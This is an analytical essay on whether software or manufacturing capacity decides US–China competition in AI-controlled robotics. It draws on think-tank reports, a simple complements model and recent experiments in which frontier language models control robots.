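*The Robot Deficit*, published in 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, compares China and the United States on a scorecard and concludes that China has a "decisive lead" in robotics for advanced manufacturing. It puts the United States narrowly ahead in innovation, mainly because of its vision-language-action models and simulation software, but well behind in industrial capacity, markets, talent and government support.

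To reach such verdicts, SCSP analysts choose several measures for each of the five categories and rate each measure's importance as high, medium or low. They then score both countries from 1 to 5 on every measure and take a weighted average for the category. They give no overall score, because that would require them to decide how much each category matters. The final verdict is a judgement based on how many categories a country leads and by how much.

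The choice of weights can decide which country leads in a close category. SCSP writes that the United States attracts the top 1% of researchers but may leave 2.4 million manufacturing jobs unfilled. As an invented example, suppose the United States scored 5 for researchers and 2 for factory workers, while China scored 3 and 5. With equal weights, China would lead by 4 to 3.5. If researchers counted three times as much as factory workers, the United States would lead by 4.25 to 3.5. SCSP lists its reliance on expert judgement among the method's limitations, along with gaps and errors in Chinese data.

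Even perfectly accurate scores would not settle whether software or factories decide national advantage in AI, because someone who believes software does could accept every score and still argue that innovation will eventually outweigh the other four categories. SCSP's analysts also infer a "self-reinforcing data advantage" from China's 54% share of industrial-robot installations in 2024, but Japan's long lead in industrial robots gave it no such advantage.

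Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer are more cautious than Cheung or SCSP. They think China's manufacturing base could let it expand production quickly "once the technology matures", which leaves open who will make it mature. Cheung expects even poor early robots to help because they generate experience, suppliers and customers. If China's advantage begins only once robots work well, a country with better software could still develop them first, but waiting for better software is a mistake if the advantage begins earlier.

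Aschenbrenner expects very capable AI to solve robotics, but Zhang Bo, a prominent AI scientist at Tsinghua University, thinks AI needs to interact with the physical world to become fully general. If Zhang is right, a lead in robots could eventually produce a lead in frontier models. However, the progress of language models so far, especially in mathematics and computer science, suggests that AI can become very capable without a body.

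Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer weigh China's strengths against its limited access to advanced AI chips, its dependence on Western force sensors and the heavy debts of its local governments. They report that most Chinese experts and industry leaders expect steady progress over five to ten years, so the people closest to China's factories and deployed robots don't expect them to decide the race quickly.

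Cheung wants the US government to copy part of China's approach by having federal agencies buy robots for dangerous work such as nuclear maintenance and disaster response. Agencies would commit to purchases in advance and pay for measured improvements. The precedent is a 2025 deal in which the Pentagon promised the American company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years and agreed to buy its magnets. But magnets already had a known use, whereas a guaranteed order for robots would help only if the robots could already do the work or nearly could.

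### The electric-car precedent

People who expect China to win often point to electric cars. *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (Trivium China, 2026) suggests humanoids could follow the same path, "building a lead that will be hard to bridge". Foreign carmakers' long experience with petrol engines did not protect them, and public customers helped Chinese manufacturers grow. Shenzhen, for instance, had replaced its entire bus fleet with electric buses by the end of 2017, most of them from the local company BYD.

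Local governments also backed competing carmakers. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer write that this wasted enormous sums and left the industry with too many factories, but eventually produced technical breakthroughs. They think the same could happen with robots.

The comparison with electric vehicles is weaker on demand. When China began its large electric-vehicle trials in 2009, Chinese customers were already buying more than 13 million vehicles a year. An electric car had to become as cheap and convenient as a product people already wanted. A humanoid has to compete with a worker, a fixed arm or a wheeled cart, any of which may do the job better. Robots also need experience in the field to improve, but few customers want to be the test case, which Trivium calls a chicken-and-egg problem.

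An electric car also had a known function and a human driver, so cheaper batteries made it a better purchase even if its software was mediocre. A robot that drops one part in ten isn't useful, however cheap its motors are. Analysts at Haitong International, cited by Economic Information Daily, think the main limit on humanoid sales has moved from mechanical performance to understanding surroundings, making decisions and coping with new situations, which are largely software problems.

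Electric cars also did not depend on a data flywheel. Their batteries became cheaper as factories made more of them and engineers improved the chemistry and production, none of which required driving data. The precedent is therefore good evidence that China can lower the price of a machine that already works, but much weaker evidence that deploying robots will make them capable. The precedent applies best to jobs such as battery testing, where manufacturers already know what the work is worth and can count the failures. Economic Daily expects humanoids to succeed in factories first, because the surroundings are more orderly there and the pressure to cut costs is greatest.

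## The case that neither is enough alone

Many people argue that a country needs both good robot software and the means to build and use robots. In *Robots Made in America*, Robbins (2026) told a congressional committee that manufacturing competitiveness "will not be determined by software alone" but by which countries combine AI, hardware, production and deployment. He runs AUVSI, a trade association for robot and drone makers that wants more federal support for the industry.

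Almost everyone agrees with the loose claim that neither software nor robotics is enough alone, since software needs a robot to lift a box and the robot needs software to move. People disagree about how far a country with plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

### A model with two inputs

Let S be the number of jobs that a country's robot software can do well enough to be worth paying for, and H the number of jobs for which the country can build and install robots. If software and hardware are perfect complements, useful robot work is W = min(S, H).

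Suppose a country has software that could handle 800,000 jobs but robots for only 200,000, so it gets 200,000 jobs done. Doubling the number of jobs the software can handle would add nothing, while doubling the number of robots would double the work done. A country with robots for 800,000 jobs but software for only 200,000 would also get 200,000 done, and 600,000 of its robots would stand idle.

Neither a software lead nor strong robotics is likely to be enough alone, because a robot completes a task only if its software picks the right movement and its hand carries it out. If the software is right 99% of the time and the hand keeps its grip 80% of the time, the robot succeeds in about 79% of attempts. Improving the software to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point, while improving the grip to 95% would raise the success rate to about 94%.

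Perfect complements are an extreme case, because better software can also get more work out of each robot, for instance by moving it faster. Economists often allow for this with a constant-elasticity function:

W = (½S^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ falls to zero, the function becomes the minimum of S and H. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function simplifies to W = 2SH/(S + H). The same country gets 2 × 800,000 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 320,000 jobs done. Doubling the software now adds 11%, and doubling the robots adds 67%.

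| Elasticity (σ) | Jobs done at the start | After doubling software | After doubling robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.5 | 320,000 | 356,000 | 533,000 |
| 1 | 400,000 | 566,000 | 566,000 |
| 2 | 450,000 | 733,000 | 583,000 |

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, the country gains more by doubling the input it already has in plenty. The usual advice to build up the scarcer input therefore holds only when substitution is fairly hard and that input is not far more expensive to double. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for robots.

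### What would count as substitution

One sign would be control software that made cheap, imprecise parts usable. A cheap gearbox has some play, so the robot's hand ends up slightly off target. A controller that tracks the hand with a camera can correct the error.

To test whether software can make up for less precise hardware, engineers could run the same tasks on two arms, one with precision gears and one with cheap ones, using old and new software. Suppose that with the old software the precise arm succeeds 95% of the time and the cheap one 60%. If the new software raised those rates to 96% and 92%, it would have made up for most of the difference in precision. If only the precise arm improved, the software would have made up for none of it. The test would have to run for months, since a cheap gearbox that works on the first day may wear out early. Software also can't make a weak motor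 stronger or increase a battery's capacity. VerWey thinks it is unclear how far AI can overcome robots' long-standing difficulties.

Hardware already replaces software in many factories. A car plant clamps every door in exactly the same position, so a precise arm can weld it without any AI. That works as long as the product is rigid and doesn't change, but VerWey notes that industrial robots fail badly with soft, stretchy materials such as textiles. The elasticity of substitution between hardware and software therefore probably varies by job, and may be high for welding car doors and low for sorting laundry. This could explain how Japan got so much work out of robots that could not learn.

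### Where each country is strong

VerWey compares countries by research, patents, investment and market position, and finds that none has a complete robot supply chain of its own.

| Measure | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of robotics articles, 2018–2023 | 16% | 28% | 7% |
| Average citations per article | 19 | 10 | 6 |
| Share of the technology industry's robotics patent filings, late 2023 | 34% | 24% | 5% |
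| Robotics companies that received investment over a decade | 327 | 263 | 47 |

China publishes more robotics research, but researchers cite American articles more often on average. With about 258,000 articles worldwide, the averages imply roughly 780,000 citations for American research and 720,000 for Chinese, which is close to a tie. The difference is larger in company research. Seven of the ten most productive academic institutions are Chinese, but no Chinese firm is among the ten companies that publish most, which include Google, Nvidia, Germany's Bosch, Japan's Honda and South Korea's Samsung.

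The patent figures are less reliable. Bank of America's analysts counted the filings in the table over a single quarter. Earlier research at VerWey's centre found that Chinese filings grew fastest between 2015 and 2019, but that universities led the filing and most applicants did not seek protection outside China.

American companies attracted about half of the roughly $100 billion that investors have put into robotics since 2018, and Chinese companies about a quarter. VerWey suspects the total is too high because it may include self-driving cars. He also cites data showing that warehouse-robot companies raised $20.5 billion in five years and humanoid companies raised $4.6 billion. Most of that combined sum therefore went to machines that already had customers.

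Different countries are strong in different parts of the robotics industry. American companies took an early lead in robot models, Japanese and German firms are strong in precision parts, and China has at least twice as many humanoid developers as the United States. VerWey cites an estimate that four companies control 75% of the industrial-robot market: ABB of Switzerland, Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, and Kuka, a Chinese-owned German firm. Measured by number of robots, that share is now too high, since Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the roughly 600,000 robots that factories installed in 2025.

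VerWey also observes that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software. If that continues, hardware will eventually become the scarcer input even in countries where software is scarcer today.

### Who puts the technology to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that adopts a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most power, whoever invented it. Such technologies, like electricity, can change most of an economy. *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses his book on the subject.

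Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through more of its industries and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics while American firms put computers to work in more kinds of business. Ding credits this wider use of computers for the American productivity boom of the 1990s. He argues that the winning country in such cases had trained many ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to their employers' needs.

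Ding's argument adds a third term to the model, W = min(S, H, U), where U is the number of jobs for which employers have the staff and organisation to use robots. He thinks China is weak on this. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he writes that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. China installs most of the world's industrial robots, but it has far fewer per factory worker than Japan, Germany or South Korea.

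Audiences often tell Ding that embodied AI is the exception. Ding (2026) responds in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* by citing an investigation by the Chinese publication LatePost. The humanoid maker Unitree earned over 70% of its 2025 revenue from research uses and less than 10% from industrial ones, and half of that industrial revenue came from corporate tours. Some of the research customers are centres that buy robots to record training data. Visitors to these centres saw robots standing idle for long periods and heard that nobody had bought the data. One centre had spent 80 million yuan on robots and resold some of them to schools.

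Those robots are surplus hardware in the model's sense. But LatePost's reporters were writing about overpriced startups, so their findings are weak evidence about the two million industrial robots in Chinese factories.

Two of the reviewers raise objections that matter for robots. Daniel Drezner points out that Ding offers no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. David Kang thinks Japan was unlikely to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people, and that its culture, including an unwillingness to reform the economy, held it back even more. He argues that China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of its output per person to match it. Ding replies that size without efficiency is a poor measure of power, and that Japan came closer than China has. Japan's GDP peaked at 71% of America's in the early 1990s, and China's is now around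 65%. Kang's point about population is stronger for robots than for power in general, because a parts maker's costs depend on the total number of gearboxes it sells.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of AI progress will. For instance, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They think such delays can be shortened, and they want researchers to work out how.

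In an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, though they do not discuss robots in factories. Electricity took decades to change factories. American factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

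A factory that installs AI-controlled robots may have to change how parts arrive, where people can walk and who does the repairs. Robbins cites an estimate that only 8.3% of American manufacturing firms use any robots, so most would be starting from nothing. American firms have more experience with business software, while Beijing can order state firms to make room for robots, so the slowness of organisations to change doesn't clearly favour either country.

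### Japan, Germany and South Korea

None of these three countries leads in AI-controlled robots, which suggests that parts and factories aren't enough. All three use robots heavily, but none has a frontier model as good as the best American or Chinese ones.

Japan has the strongest robot industry of the three. Honda's ASIMO was a pioneering humanoid, and Japanese suppliers dominate the market for some of the precision gears that robot joints need. For AI, however, Japan's robot makers have turned to Nvidia, an American company. In July 2026, Fujitsu, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries jointly announced that they would use Nvidia's technology (Associated Press, *Fujitsu and leading Japanese robotics companies to use Nvidia technology in*, 2026). At least ten Japanese organisations, including Hitachi and Sony, also intend to join Nvidia's coalition for building open physical AI models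 (Evertiq, *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI*, 2026).

CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that the Japanese government will put around $6 billion into a homegrown model and aims to have 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040. That investment is less than 1% of what America's biggest technology companies expect to spend on computing clusters this year. The robot target is about 22 times the number of industrial robots in Japanese factories today, although it covers more than a dozen sectors.

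German companies are particularly strong in grippers, and German carmakers are among the heaviest users of robots. But the Chinese appliance maker Midea took over Kuka, Germany's best-known robot company, in 2017, and BMW tested a humanoid from the American company Figure. Germany is also not on VerWey's list of the five countries with the most robotics companies receiving investment. It still sells parts that robot makers elsewhere need, but selling them has not made it a leader in the newest robots.

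South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, which VerWey attributes to economic need rather than government orders. The Korean carmaker Hyundai bought control of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2021. Boston Dynamics still operates in the United States. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to put Gemini robot models into its Atlas humanoid. So a Korean company owns one of the most advanced humanoids, but Americans design the body and supply much of the AI.

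These cases count against the idea that strength in parts and factories is enough, at least on the scale of a medium-sized country. They fit the complements view, but they fit equally well with the view that software is decisive. All three countries also obtained American software, so a national shortage need not limit a country whose companies can buy what they lack. The shortage then affects who earns the money, because when two inputs are close complements, extra units of the plentiful one are worth little and the owner of the scarce one can charge a high price.

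### How the other two camps reply

People who think software decides the outcome can accept the model for 2026 and still object that it treats H as fixed. Very capable AI could design cheaper motors and plan the factories to make them, so more S would also produce more H. Kapoor and colleagues call the general form of this view technological determinism and say many AI chief executives hold it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Hardware research falls somewhere between the two kinds, since wear tests on parts give a clear answer but take a long time.

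Supporters of the factory view reply that China will soon have everything it needs. Greeven (2026), in *‘China shock 3.0’ is coming. And it’ll be AI-powered robots*, says China leads in manufacturing and has the world's biggest training ground and the leading open-source AI models. Fulcrum's *The AI-Robotics Revolution, China-US Rivalry and Southeast Asia* says Chinese firms are faster at deployment, although some American companies may still lead on technical measures. It compares the Chinese firms' position to the one that made China dominant in drones and electric cars.

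A RAND study of 1,181 American and Chinese AI developers gives this view some support. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that RAND found a smaller gap in foundation models than many people assume. More of the Chinese companies work on robotics, self-driving and manufacturing, while more of the American ones work on software, healthcare and science. However, the study counts companies, which does not show how good their robots are.

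Software is also easier to copy than a factory, which favors the factory view but is missing from the simple model. If the country with 800,000 robots and software for only 200,000 jobs adopted a free AI model that could do 600,000 jobs, its useful work would triple almost at once. The country with 200,000 robots would need years to build the robots it lacks. But copying works only if the free model is good enough and runs on the robots the country already has. Chinese executives' complaints about the robot brain suggest that no such model exists yet.

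## Whether better language models make better robots

If ability carries over from language models to robots, a robot should improve when engineers give it a better language model and change nothing else. Researchers had mostly run this test with small models until November 2026, when *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a model with 552 billion parameters. The big model helped most when the robot had few examples to learn from or faced a changed scene. Two months earlier, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no training for the tasks, beat 40 trained robot models on a simulated benchmark. The researchers had to stop testing it on real robot arms after it damaged equipment.

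### What a robot model inherits

π0, the 2024 model from Physical Intelligence, has two main parts. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes them as PaliGemma, an open VLM, and an "action expert", a network that produces the movements. PaliGemma has about 3 billion parameters and can already connect words with objects. The action expert starts out knowing nothing.

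Engineers train the action expert by flow matching. They take a demonstrated movement A and mix it with random noise ε:

A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Training adjusts the expert to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. On the robot, the expert starts with pure noise and uses these predictions to turn it into a usable movement. A comes from robot demonstrations, not from the web text and pictures used to train PaliGemma. Figure's Helix, which uses a 7-billion-parameter VLM, has the same division.

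Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, measured how much of a VLM's knowledge is useful for control. They added the same small component that outputs movements to nine open VLMs and trained each on the same robot data in simulation. Performance collapsed on two of the three benchmarks when models had no VLM training, so that training matters. But when the researchers froze the part that processes images, so that robot data could not change it, PaliGemma's success rate on one benchmark fell from 55% to 13%, and that of a small Qwen model fell from 48% to 24%. Freezing the table that stores word meanings lowered success rates by only one to three percentage points.

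The VLM's vocabulary carried over almost intact, but its image processing needed retraining. Unfamiliar computer graphics were not the main reason. When the researchers first taught the image part of another Qwen model to predict robot actions from real photographs and then froze it, success still rose by 18 points. Answering a question about a picture may only require knowing that a cup is there, while gripping the cup requires locating its rim.

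### Weak coupling and the leapfrog

In *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, August 2026), Amelia Michael argues that robotics now depends only weakly on frontier models. Robot developers borrow a small open vision-language model (VLM) and the general lesson that more training data helps, but otherwise they try to scale their own models on their own data. Once a VLM can parse the command and reliably identify the objects on a table, a better one doesn't necessarily plan movements better. She cites π0 and Helix as examples.

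Michael also observes that new frontier models don't seem to affect robotics dramatically. One exception she found is Waddle Labs, a startup that wants language-model agents to control robots by writing code or calling VLAs. She doesn't know how well its approach works. If she is right that progress in language models is only weakly linked to progress in robotics, America's lead in closed models does little for its robots today.

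She thinks this could change abruptly. Above some level of ability, a frontier model might speed up robotics in one of four ways:

- It could control robots itself. A fast enough model might handle every joint, but she thinks it more likely that a model would first make the high-level decisions and call VLAs or simpler controllers for the movements.
- It could build better simulations. Today's simulators get friction and similar effects wrong, so a hand that handles delicate objects still needs real practice. A strong model might work out the missing physics.
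- It could infer the missing motor commands from video that already exists.
- It could invent better training methods, perhaps even deriving an accurate world model largely from existing knowledge.

None of these would necessarily require much new robot data. A robotics lab might train a far better robot soon after a frontier model came out, and forecasts based on the slow growth of teleoperation data would have been too pessimistic.

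Michael adds two caveats. The first, which she calls "a very real possibility", is that advanced robots may need data that people can only collect slowly. She suggests that coding agents' failure to accelerate robotics dramatically so far might be evidence for this. The second is that ordinary VLA training might reach human-level ability first, which would make the leapfrog irrelevant. She also mentions that Figure trained a navigation skill on human video alone, but Figure seems to have collected the video for that purpose, and the robot's motion control still came from teleoperation and simulation.

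She doesn't say how capable a model would have to be, so slow progress can't disprove the leapfrog part of her argument. The weak-coupling part is easier to test.

### Swapping the language model

Most of the earlier experiments support her. *AVA-VLA* (2025) compares two language models, one fourteen times larger than the other, in the same existing robot design. On long simulated tabletop tasks, the robot succeeded 89.4% of the time with the smaller model and 90.0% with the larger. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on robot data reached 94.5%.

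In the *VLM4VLA* experiments, VLMs that answered questions about pictures better also controlled robots better on one of the three benchmarks, but the other two showed no apparent relation. On one of those two, Kosmos-2, the smallest VLM tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, succeeded 60% of the time, against 45% for a Qwen model with about 31 billion. Training the Qwen models on robot-related questions, such as how far apart two objects are, improved their answers but not their control. Results on real robots in *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) were also mixed. PaliGemma2 was the only one of three VLMs that ever folded a shirt, although the newer Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks.

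Yu and colleagues compared VLMs that differed much more in size. They froze each VLM and trained an identical action model with it on the same demonstrations. The largest VLM was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the smaller ones came from Nvidia and Alibaba.

| Simulated test, success rate | 2 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, 5 demonstrations each | 39% | 61% | 77% |
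| Familiar tasks, 50 demonstrations each | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Changed objects and surroundings | 23% | 30% | 45% |
| Unfamiliar kitchens, 100 demonstrations each | 45% | 43% | 55% |

The largest model had no advantage over the 32-billion-parameter model when both had 50 demonstrations per task. But it did slightly better with only ten demonstrations than the 2-billion-parameter model did with 50, so a better VLM can replace some robot data, at least in simulation. It added little to finger control. The average on five two-handed tasks with fully randomised scenes rose only from 22% with the best small model to 24%.

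They also had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it to the other hand and plug it in. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the largest VLM, which has 552 billion parameters, and in 4 of 10 with a 2-billion-parameter one. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with the VLM from π0.5, a successor to π0 trained on a large collection of robot data. So robot data brought a smaller model almost level with the largest one.

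This experiment isolates the effect of model size better than the others, but not completely. DeepSeek's model has a different design from the smaller ones and may have had more detail to work with, since it received 568 units of input per observation in the kitchen test and they received 212. Freezing may also have handicapped the small VLMs, given how badly PaliGemma and Qwen did in *VLM4VLA* when their image processing could not adapt. Both differences favour the largest model, so the true effect of scale is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

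This method reads a VLM's internal values, which requires access to the model's weights. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but an outside robot maker can only send pictures and questions to a closed American model, however good it is.

### Language models at the controls

However, outsiders can ask a closed model for the movements directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in July, tried this with twelve general-purpose models. Half were versions of Claude, from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, and the rest included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In simulation, the models controlled a seven-joint arm, a Unitree quadruped and humanoid, and simple machines such as a balancing pendulum. They also controlled a real Unitree quadruped. Depending on the test, a model set each movement itself, wrote a control program, trained a controller by trial and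 error, or sent commands to a pretrained movement policy.

Direct control mostly failed. On 40 kitchen tasks with the arm, such as putting a plate on the stove, success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview highest at 11 successes in 200 trials. No model got the humanoid up from the floor, though newer Claude models kept it balanced longer when it started upright. Programs did better with the quadruped, and those written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept it balanced for nearly two seconds.

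The researchers paused the legged simulations while a model computed its next decision, so slow computation can't explain the failures, and faster chips alone would not fix them. Real-time control would need about 83 decisions a second, and the models made 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

Pretrained policies helped a lot. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks when a walking policy moved the quadruped's legs, but every model failed to steer the real quadruped through a full lap of an office corridor. For the arm, the researchers let each model accept, edit or replace the movements proposed by MolmoAct, an existing VLA. Every model did far better than when it controlled the arm directly, but worse than MolmoAct alone, because the models overrode good proposals. In a small test of 36 trials, Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of three new tasks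 that MolmoAct never completed.

Extra reasoning made little difference to most models. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. This suggests that it often planned the right actions but got the positions of objects wrong.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did much better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, using ordinary geometry software to turn its target positions into joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, compared with 19.3% for the best of the trained robot models. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9%, and a DeepSeek model, tested in fewer trials, in 1.9%. The comparison slightly favors the language models, because they received written descriptions of each task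 and the robot models did not.

Astra and the robot models succeeded at different tasks. Astra arranged number blocks into the largest possible number 60% of the time and solved an equation with blocks 40% of the time, while the best robot models managed 5% and 0%. But it never inserted the test tubes, which one robot model did 59% of the time. Across the precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 20% for the strongest robot model.

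These results count against part of Michael's argument. Small VLMs may be good enough to interpret "pick up the cup", but the robot models built on them nearly always fail when the instruction requires some reasoning. The jump from 0.9% to 22.5% also shows that a new frontier model can greatly improve robot control.

*JustRUA* (2026) reviews several other studies of Astra as a robot controller. Separately, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra completed 92% of a set of simulated tasks that depend on remembering earlier events. The best trained model on the leaderboard completed 61%, or about 76% with nine times more training data.

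The Chinese robot company Galbot combined Astra with π0.5 in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 26% of trials, and the two together succeeded in 48%, with Astra generating or correcting only 14% of the control steps. π0.5 alone succeeded in about 16%, according to published results. Claude models had made MolmoAct worse at the tasks it was trained for, but Astra had more to correct because π0.5 was weak on most of these ten tasks.

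Galbot also found limits to this method. Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand around an object it was already holding, and it failed in all five attempts to get a simulated humanoid to the end of an obstacle course. Thirty seconds of the humanoid's movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total.

### Which skills matter

Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, have almost the same score (61.2 and 60.9) on the general intelligence index in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post, but Astra is a much better robot controller. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 17 rounds of practice on each of 18 RoboDojo tasks, letting them save code and notes between rounds. Astra solved 15 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

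Li and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on 17 public benchmarks. Spatial reasoning scores correlated most strongly with success on the first attempt, and visual perception scores with recovery from failure. Coding scores had the weakest correlation with every measure, and GPT-5.6 Sol beats Astra on some coding tests. Six models are too few to establish causes, but the pattern is consistent with the cursor's effect on Mythos Preview. A country's lead in mathematics or programming models may therefore not predict how well its robots perform.

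Astra's ability may also come partly from robot data. OpenAI includes no robotics results in its launch post and says nothing about robot recordings in Astra's training. But Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* reports that the company employs about 100 people to steer robot arms and record the movements. If Astra learned from such recordings, its scores overstate how much training on text and pictures alone helps a model control robots.

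### Google's two layers

Google is the only leading frontier developer with a full line of robot models. Its Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, can make a humanoid walk across a room and tidy up. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it can also tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with the 22-joint hand of Apollo, an American humanoid. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reports that the same vision-language-action model can run tabletop arms and coordinate several robots.

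Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that makes the system's long plans, can check progress on live video and look things up with Google Search. It has steered a Boston Dynamics quadruped to fetch a snack. This layer is the closest to an ordinary frontier model, but Google still trains it specially. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the previous version, ER 1.6, beat its predecessor and the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash on tests such as reading instruments.

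None of these comparisons keeps the robot data fixed, so Google's progress could come from better Gemini models, more robot data or both. Google DeepMind sells access to ER 2 over the internet and requires no particular hardware, so robot makers can use this layer without building a frontier model.

### Coding agents in the robotics lab

Language models might also help robots indirectly, by doing the work of robotics engineers. In the first round of Project Fetch, Anthropic randomly assigned employees to teams with or without Claude and asked them to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. In June 2026 it gave the task to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. Benzinga reports that Opus was at least ten times faster than the human teams on every step that any of them had completed. Opus still had trouble guiding the ball back, and Anthropic points out that neither round involved the harder work of developing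 low-level control.

Agents are less reliable when they have to write the robot's movements as code. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes CaP-X, a test by researchers at Nvidia and three American universities in which none of twelve frontier models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. Extra computation and better tools narrowed the gap. Berman and colleagues gave models a GPU and four hours to train controllers to make the simulated quadruped and humanoid stand up. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview consistently produced the best controllers, but no model's controller could make the humanoid stand up.

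These tests cover separate engineering jobs, and none measures whether a laboratory with coding agents develops better robot models sooner. The most direct evidence is still Michael's impression that coding agents haven't transformed the field. If she is right, one reason may be that people still have to record demonstrations and run trials, no matter how fast the programming goes.

### What has followed frontier models

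Frontier models have made robots better at interpreting unusual instructions, finding their way, remembering earlier events and trying something else after a failure. Robots also need fewer demonstrations when their vision-language model is large. Frontier models have helped much less with balance and finger control, which robots still learn mainly through specialised training. The best general models fail at both even when a simulator pauses until they respond.

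Precision is harder to classify. Astra did badly at precise work when it generated the movements itself, yet a large VLM seems to have helped a trained action model plug in a charger. Frontier models may represent shapes and positions well enough to help with fine work, as long as a network trained on robot data produces the movement.

Weak coupling therefore still describes robots that repeat a familiar job after training on plenty of demonstrations, as many factory robots do, but it poorly describes robots whose instructions and surroundings keep changing. Of Michael's four routes to a leapfrog, only the first, frontier models that control robots, has produced strong results so far.

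The United States has an advantage in that first route, since Astra succeeded about twelve times as often as the DeepSeek model on RoboDojo. But Galbot could use Astra from China and helped build ScaleVLA on a Chinese model that anyone can download. An American lead in frontier models would help American robots most if the best models stayed closed, foreign robot makers lost access to them, and the jobs in demand required more judgement than dexterity.

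## How much computing power robot learning needs

Heim estimates that the United States has about six times as much AI computing capacity as China. That would be a large advantage in robotics if robot developers were short of chips, but most of the evidence suggests that they are shorter of data. However, some newer training methods use chips to make up for missing data.

### About one percent of frontier compute

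Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, found that the largest robot manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. Its researchers estimated training compute for 26 models whose developers had tested them on real manipulation tasks. They kept the 14 that were among the five largest to date at release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time. They did the same for frontier models since 2018. On 6 August 2025, the compute trend for frontier models was 100 times higher than the trend for robot manipulation models.

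| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Helix (Figure) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| GR00T N1.5 (Nvidia) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| PaLM-SayCan (Google) | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu AI, language model) | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI, language model) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

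The 1% figure compares trend lines, and the individual robot models of 2025 fall well below it, partly because an outlier, PaLM-SayCan, pulls the robot line up. PaLM-SayCan took its plans from a very large language model that Google had already trained, and Epoch counts the full training history of any network that affects a robot's actions. Robot-specific training uses much less compute. In a subset of ten models, GR00T N1.5 used the most for this training, about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly a sixth of its total.

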